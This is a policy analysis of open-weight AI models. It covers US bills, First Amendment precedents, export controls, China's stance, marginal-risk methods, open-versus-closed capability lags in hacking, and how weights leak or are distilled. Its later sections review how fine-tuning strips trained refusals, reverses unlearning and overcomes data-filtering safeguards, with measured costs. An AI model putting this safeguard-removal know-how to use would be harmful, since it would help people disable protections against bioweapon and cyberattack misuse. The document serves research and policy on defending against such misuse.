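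Opponents also argue that a ban on a published model would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy accepts that some people would evade it, as they evade gun laws, but says that governments could still make banned weights harder to find and run by acting against hosting sites and cloud providers. He proposes cooperation with China to deal with offshore copies. His case is weaker for models that fit on a laptop than for those that need a data centre.

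By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models. The news site's later survey, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes them:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
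| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. None has become law, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. Schiff's approval requirement would suit open weights best, because the regulator would decide while the developer still had the only copy.

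### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law that stops an American developer from publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they publish. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government classified as a munition and subjected to export controls for much of the 1990s.

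Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 two of three appeals judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too little court review. The ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that court decided.

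Other courts allowed the government more control over code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge upheld a ban on exporting a disk of encryption code, although the government let people export the same code in a printed book. The appeals judges in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) agreed with Bernstein that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason and can show that the harm is real.

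Opponents of licensing can argue that researchers publish weights, like code, so that others can study and improve them. The *Junger* judges likened code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't. The comparison between weights and code is imperfect, because nobody reads billions of weights the way programmers read source code. Researchers learn from weights only by running programs on them, so in that respect weights are closer to object code.

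Even if weights are speech, a court might accept a narrow restriction on a model that is exceptionally good at, for instance, designing biological weapons. A ban would be harder to defend if people could already download a similar model, because it would prevent little harm. The government would have almost no case for restricting the small lab's model, whose distinguishing ability, after the re-uploader's changes, is writing like a local newspaper.

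*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, which it considers unclear. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): the censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and a court must promptly review the decision. A licensing law with similar limits would be slower to use than the June letter but much easier to defend in court.

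### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

In July the debate shifted to Chinese open-weight models. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. Companies that relied on open models, or sold the hardware to run them, worried that restrictions would follow.

An industry letter published that month defended open weights on economic grounds (copy posted by Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that America will win at AI by spreading it through factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses. They say that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. These are good reasons not to ban open models in general, but they do not settle what a government should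 do about one unusually dangerous model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never advocated a ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

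The same test could still affect hosted models and models with published weights very differently. Some models may be safe to release only with a host's filters and monitoring, and a testing requirement would effectively ban publishing their weights. That may be right when the danger is severe, but Anthropic would benefit commercially because it sells hosted models that compete with free ones.

A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. If that is right, controls on chips and access may only shift development to other countries.

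### Khawam's case for narrower controls

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between a general ban and leaving open models alone. He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints", where a few companies control something many others need.

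Amodei wants to control chips, which developers need to train a powerful model. The 2025 rule also put pressure on cloud companies that rent out computers for training, and MacCarthy would have the government act against the sites and cloud services through which people obtain and run banned weights. A licence requirement makes more sense at these points than on a public download page, because a seller or cloud company has an identifiable customer to check.

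The narrower approach works best for very large models, because few companies can train one and most users have to rent the hardware. The local publisher in the example case, however, runs a small model on a computer he bought in an ordinary shop. No export official would have a reason to look at that sale.

### China between openness and security

American rules have limited effect on open weights as long as Chinese developers keep publishing strong models. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not made a final decision to let them do so. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness" but also called for security and controllability. Chinese rules on generative AI likewise require the state to give equal weight to development and security.

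Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, so he infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases also benefit China by putting its technology into foreign companies' products and helping start-ups attract investors and staff. They ease the shortage of advanced chips too, because users run the models on their own computers.

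Webster thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to prompt a crackdown on open models than dissidents using them to organise. Some observers expect the latter, but he doubts it because identity checks and surveillance would make it difficult to reach many people online in China whatever model the organisers used. Chinese companies and agencies, like others, run software with unrepaired flaws, and an attacker can use a downloaded Chinese model against them as easily as against anyone else. A serious attack of that kind might lead Beijing to restrict the next release.

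## Whether withholding weights buys useful time

A developer that keeps its weights private, or a government that orders it to, expects to gain something from the delay. Somebody else may publish a similar model a few months later, so the gain depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. The case for withholding has five premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. People can remove the safeguards from downloaded copies.
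3. The model would add harm beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.
4. Withholding the weights keeps the model's abilities from people who would misuse them for a meaningful time.
5. The harm avoided in that time exceeds the cost of doing without the weights.

The argument for withholding weights depends on all five premises. In general, the release of an open-weight model can't be undone, and its safeguards can be removed. The added harm from release, the time gained by withholding and the downsides of withholding vary from model to model, and most of the disagreement is about these three.

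### Irreversible release and removable safeguards

Even people who favour openness tend to accept that release is irreversible. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal web-publishing project, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting open weights, although its author would allow publication by default.

One objection is that released weights can stop being dangerous even though they remain available. GPT-2's weights are still online, but few people worry about them because spam filters and readers have had years to adapt and better models have replaced it. A model that finds software flaws may also become less dangerous once people have fixed the flaws it can find. This is less likely with a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because human immune systems can't be patched like software. Irreversibility doesn't show that a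 release is harmful, but it prevents a developer who misjudges the harm from correcting the mistake.

Critics of withholding also point out that hosted models have weak safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that attackers who got ten tries could still get malicious instructions past major models' defences about half the time. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of its hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. He concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness.

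He is right that the weakness is shared, but a host can still respond to such an attack, whereas an attack on published weights has to succeed only once. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to run without special skill. Some models hardly need their safeguards removed. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model refused none of the institute's hacking tasks.

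### What marginal risk means

Whether a model adds harm depends on what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or technologies that existed before. In symbols, it is

*M* = *R*<sub>release</sub> − *R*<sub>baseline</sub>,

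where *R* is the risk of a particular kind of misuse. The definition leaves out accidents, and the answer changes with the baseline. A model that explains how to write a phishing email may add little compared with a web search and a good deal compared with a hosted model whose filters block the request.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The assessor

1. names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
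2. estimates how much of this misuse happens without open models;
3. describes the defences that already exist;
4. looks for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. asks how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model and because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and the results had already hurt victims.

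The February 2024 judgement on software flaws is out of date. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing by June 2026 how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. Forum talk is weak evidence of successful attacks, but the test results below make it hard to still call the marginal risk low.

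OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than before to what the models added to existing technology, because it could do little after release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse and compared it with open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which it tested as published. This probably overstated what gpt-oss added, since an attacker could have fine-tuned the other models too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that leading open models did about as well.

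Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of. The method does settle some easy cases, such as the small lab's news-writing model, whose marginal risk is close to zero.

### Ten releases that each add 5 percent

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. If ten developers use the full allowance one after another, the total risk rises by about 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). The increase is more than 50% because each new 5% applies to a total that earlier releases have already raised. After 15 such releases, all within the rule, the risk has more than doubled.

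*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with previous open releases "a slippery slope". Hosted models are also an unreliable baseline. A developer might publish weights on the ground that a hosted model already offers the same dangerous help. If the host blocked that help a month later, the published weights would still be available, but the reason for publishing them would no longer hold.

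Every release could instead be compared with a fixed date, such as the start of 2024. The tenth developer could fairly object that its own model accounts for only about 8 of the 63 percentage points, so holding it back alone would leave the other 55 in place. Comparison with the last release is the right way to find out what one decision changes. Whether the rule is tolerable when everybody follows it is a question for governments and for developers acting together, and they can answer it properly by comparing with a fixed date.

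The cumulative total also has to include improvements in defence. If better defences cut the risk by 5% between releases, they nearly cancel the risk that each release adds, and after ten releases the risk is about where it began. A regulator who counted only the releases would wrongly conclude that the risk was growing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A withheld ability stays scarce only until somebody publishes a model that has it. Researchers estimate how long that takes by measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

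*Open-weight models* collects a series of such estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into an index of general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a frontier score and the first open model to match it. CAISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, and its parent agency, NIST, published the results. AISI concentrates on hacking, most fully in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

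| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI's general index |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months | Same index, average since January |
| General | June 2026 | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on another combined index (yaroslavvb) |
| General | 2026 | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on CAISI's tests (NIST) |
| General | December 2026 | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) |
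| Spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI's tasks and simulated networks |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index |
| Hacking | December 2026 | About 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 (AISI) |

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on one general measure and about six months behind on another. The lag also varies by model. On a single day, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

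For its July study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally needed an expert of ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag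 of 6 to 10 months.

In December AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held". Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Claude Mythos 5, and that each success cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that both can sometimes succeed. Neither took over the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into.

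A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American assessment in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

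The formula can also understate how long an ability stays scarce. It measures the lag on the day an open model appears, when the gap is smallest. An ability that the open model narrowly lacks stays exclusive to closed developers until the next open release, which may be months away.

None of these estimates measures a lag in biology. The small difference OpenAI found in 2025 was in scores on one test, and AISI says its hacking results support no inferences about other abilities. The length of the delay is therefore least certain for biological dangers, which would best justify withholding weights.

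### How withheld abilities get out

The lag describes what has happened on average. A particular model can escape much sooner if someone leaks or steals the weights.

The standard example of a leak is Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. Programmers soon had compressed versions running on laptops. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked shortly before its planned release. The report advises developers of closed models to prepare for leaks by using protections designed for open ones. In all three leaks, people outside the company already had the file or were about to receive it.

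To steal a model's weights, a thief has to get into the developer's systems or already work there. The size of the weights helps the defender a little. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 18 hours, which gives a company that limits and watches outgoing traffic a chance to notice. An insider could avoid this by copying the weights onto a hard drive. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The case concerned designs and software, not a model's weights, but it shows that employees can take valuable files from a large developer.

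A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Withholding would then have failed against one of the most capable adversaries while still working against ordinary criminals, and no estimate of the lag would account for the theft.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require the other model's weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did and cost less than $600 to make. But distillation copies only what appears in the answers and still requires a good model to start from, so it can shorten the lag behind the original model more easily than eliminate it.

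Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but if the claim is broadly right, withholding weights while selling public access protects a model's abilities from being copied less than it appears to. Restricting the hosted model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, protects them better.

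Finally, other developers can work out how to build an equally good model. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 despite American restrictions on advanced chips. DeepSeek presented it as a rival to the best closed models at a fraction of their cost. OpenAI alleged at the time that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a rival's progress was independent, but it makes no difference to someone who downloads the model.

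### What a delay is worth

An invented example shows how much the length of a delay can matter. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. After *t* days, the share of flaws still unfixed is (1/2)<sup>*t*/30</sup>.

| Delay | Share still open | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 72% | 724 |
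| 30 days | 50% | 500 |
| 93 days | 12% | 117 |
| 180 days | About 2% | 16 |

Z.ai announced a 14-day delay for GLM-5.3, and 180 days falls within the range that AISI and Epoch AI estimate for hacking. In this example, a 14-day delay leaves attackers most of what they could have had on the first day, while a 180-day delay leaves them very little.

The result depends heavily on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they needed 90 days to fix half, 90% would still be open after two weeks and 25% after 180 days. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws. If they added 100 every 30 days and repair continued at the original speed, 158 flaws would be open after 180 days instead of 16, and the number would level off at about 144. Further delay would then gain almost nothing. An attacker may need only one flaw, so fixing 98% of them does not reduce the danger by 98%.

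Some defenders can fix bugs very fast. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it gained access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla has paid security staff and was invited to use the model, while volunteers maintain much of the world's software in their spare time.

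Attackers can also work backwards from published fixes, as the test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Companies that take months to install updates would therefore gain little from a two-week delay, even if every maintainer had finished on time.

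### What waiting costs

During the delay, defenders outside the privileged group have to manage without the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes both sides of the dispute over whether having it would help them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His critic Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The hospital's difficulty is a reason to give defenders access first. It is less clearly a reason to limit them to hosted access, because a hosted model may refuse their requests in an emergency.

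AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. Cheap models help both small security teams searching their own code and criminals searching other people's.

Gomes is more concerned about countries that cannot train their own models. According to figures he cites, only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the processors that AI needs, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Many other countries can only get a model that no foreign company can switch off by downloading one. This is a good argument against restricting open weights in general. It has less force against delaying one exceptionally dangerous model, because other models remain available and the local uses Gomes describes mostly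 involve small models that run on ordinary servers.

The harm that withholding avoids may also be smaller than its supporters think. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become public by accident in April. By the time he wrote, GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same level and its weights had been public for more than a month, but he saw little evidence of new damage. Later that month, there was a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

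The defenders' head start weakens Lambert's comparison, whatever the October disclosures show. Criminals got GLM-5.3 in late August, after defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If Mythos had been released publicly in April, attackers and defenders would have got it on the same day. A quiet September may therefore be evidence that the delay worked. But the disclosures do not prove that open models caused the trouble, since many of the people reporting flaws are defenders, who also use closed models.

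### The argument that withholding is futile

Opponents of withholding often say that it achieves nothing, because somebody else will publish a similar model anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes this argument about hacking. He wrote after the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

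1. Another developer will soon publish a comparable model.
2. People who want to misuse such a model will use that one.
3. Withholding therefore prevents almost no harm.
4. Withholding has real costs, so the developer should publish.

The prediction about other developers has a good record. In hacking, open models have matched closed ones within a year throughout the period AISI has reported on, and Martin quotes the British government's National Cyber Security Centre as expecting today's closed frontier to reach open models in 2027. But the prediction depends on releases by a handful of companies, several of them in China, where the government could stop the next one. It is also partly self-fulfilling. If every capable developer publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction comes true without anyone testing whether restraint was possible. Defenders of the futility argument can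 correctly reply that one company's restraint would not change this, but they usually overlook that this is a reason for developers to agree on a common rule.

Determined misusers would probably switch to the other model, but they would have to wait for it and use something weaker until it arrived. Large models also need expensive hardware, which limits how many people can switch without renting it from a provider who might ask what it is for.

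The weakest step in the argument is from "a comparable model will appear soon" to "publishing now does almost no harm". If a comparable model will appear in five months, publishing now gives attackers five extra months. In the worked example, defenders would use that time to fix about 97% of the flaws. The step is sound only if a comparable model already exists, as it does for the small lab's news-writing model, or if nobody would use the time.

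The claim that substitutes are near is also in tension with the claim that withholding has serious drawbacks. A substitute good enough for criminals is usually good enough for hospitals and researchers as well. If one is about to appear, withholding prevents little harm, and the public loses little by waiting. The main loser is the developer, which gives up customers and reputation to the company that publishes first, but that loss doesn't give anyone else a reason to want the release.

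*Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, argues that governments should block a release only if they have clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel. It defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, and its author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open model had reached that level. But clear evidence of a catastrophe may come only after the release, when it is too late to block it. Someone concerned that a release can't be undone might instead ask the developer for evidence that the model is safe.

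Gomes argues that restriction can be worse than futile. He expects people who lose access and have no supervised alternative to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they are doing. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

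Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows what happens when a developer keeps a model's weights private, because the smugglers wanted chips and the employees were mostly using hosted services. Evasion can also be partial. If 80 of 100 would-be misusers find another model and 20 give up, the restriction has shifted most of the risk to other models but still removed some of it.

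The argument also assumes that people's use of AI is being monitored to begin with. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them at home is already unmonitored, so withholding the next model does not reduce oversight of him. A loss of oversight is more plausible when a government cuts off a hosted model. After the export controls of June 2026, for example, a programmer abroad could no longer be monitored if he replaced Claude Fable 5 with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

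## Safeguards built into the weights

The filters that screen a hosted model's prompts and answers are separate programs on the provider's computers, so a person who downloads the weights does not get the filters. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers sometimes publish a filter along with an open-weight model. A bank that runs a downloaded chatbot for its customers may well use that filter, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can trivially switch it off.

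Only the safeguards that a developer trains into the weights reach every user. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, try to remove knowledge from it afterwards, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or train it in a way that makes later changes difficult. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any of these safeguards. A safeguard's practical value therefore depends on how much money, skill and data it takes to defeat it.

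### Trained refusal

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In a shorter, later stage, the developer rewards it for declining harmful requests. This changes the weights so that refusal becomes the most likely response to such a request, but the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the model.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested this safeguard by training the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI has more expertise than most attackers, but removing refusals is cheap. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically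 to disable their safeguards.

Tse and colleagues warn that refusals can also weaken by accident, when a model is fine-tuned on common, harmless datasets. If the small lab in the example case had trained its model to refuse to write political news, the re-uploader's training on local newspapers might have undone that without his noticing. Refusal would also have been a poor match for the lab's rule, which allows political text if readers learn that AI wrote it. The model has no information about what the publisher will tell his readers.

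### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model further to disrupt how it processes text on one subject while leaving other subjects alone. One common method pushes the numbers the model computes internally from such text towards a random pattern. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model to process harmful text differently, so that it can no longer use what it learned.

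Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested how well unlearning lasts. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general material (tokens are the fragments into which a model divides text), plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then used an unlearning method to remove subjects from a trained model, and simulated an attack by fine-tuning it on 512 passages from a removed subject.

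The model recovered almost to the level of one that had never unlearned anything, while models that had never seen the material recovered much less. Roland and colleagues conclude that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature, in which attackers have repeatedly undone unlearning within dozens of training steps (each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples).

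### Deep Ignorance

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a subject out of the training data makes a safeguard last longer. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without material related to biological weapons. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific and instructional material.

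Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and let about 92% of the general training documents through. The second was a small classifier that checked whether each flagged document was about the unwanted subject. Running it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

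O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model judges each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the filter also discarded many harmless documents, and standard tests could miss some of the effects.

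The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected by circuit breaking withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is an advantage for open-weight models, because most people who adapt a model have no harmful purpose and will not check its safeguards.

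Filtering stopped working as a safeguard when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper could read it himself, so the model adds little. This is a good argument when one abstract contains the solution, but it is less convincing when the model has to combine fifty papers that a novice could not follow.

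The team also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the test.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But if one person does this and shares the retrained model, nobody else needs the data.

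### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article lost only its unwanted passages. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

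Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical requests better than unfiltered ones did. This goes against some researchers' earlier worry that a model which knows nothing about a danger cannot learn to refuse requests about it.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which biologists use for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. These models could help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without virus proteins. Leaving out the virus proteins made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. In the largest model, though, the researchers could be confident of a decline for only one virus family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning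 on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

The seven-thousandfold handicap is compatible with the $80 repair cost because the handicap compares how efficiently two models learned from general text. An attacker trains only on text about the missing subject, which probably teaches that subject far faster.

Filtering can also fail to show any effect. OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Developers probably have to remove nearly all of the relevant material, since a model can still learn a good deal from half a dataset.

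The studies by Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered equivalents. This is encouraging, but the larger gpt-oss model is about 17 times the size of the largest model in any of these experiments. It is less clear that larger filtered models are harder to retrain. Larger protein models were harder to repair, but in the next experiment the amount of text needed to retrain a filtered model was about the same at every size.

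### Training against later tampering

A developer can also train a model to resist the attack. One approach is to disturb the model's internal calculations during training in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, while training it to behave well anyway. O'Brien and colleagues added this to circuit breaking and found that the combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such defences often say they withstand thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, even the best held for only several hundred steps.

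Those methods start from a finished model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead intervened during pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the discarded documents for one step in reverse, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with 1.03 billion weights.

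| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | 2.09 million | 20 times |

General ability hardly changed, though ability in biology fell slightly more than with filtering alone. The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, and an attacker could train on that much text very quickly. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

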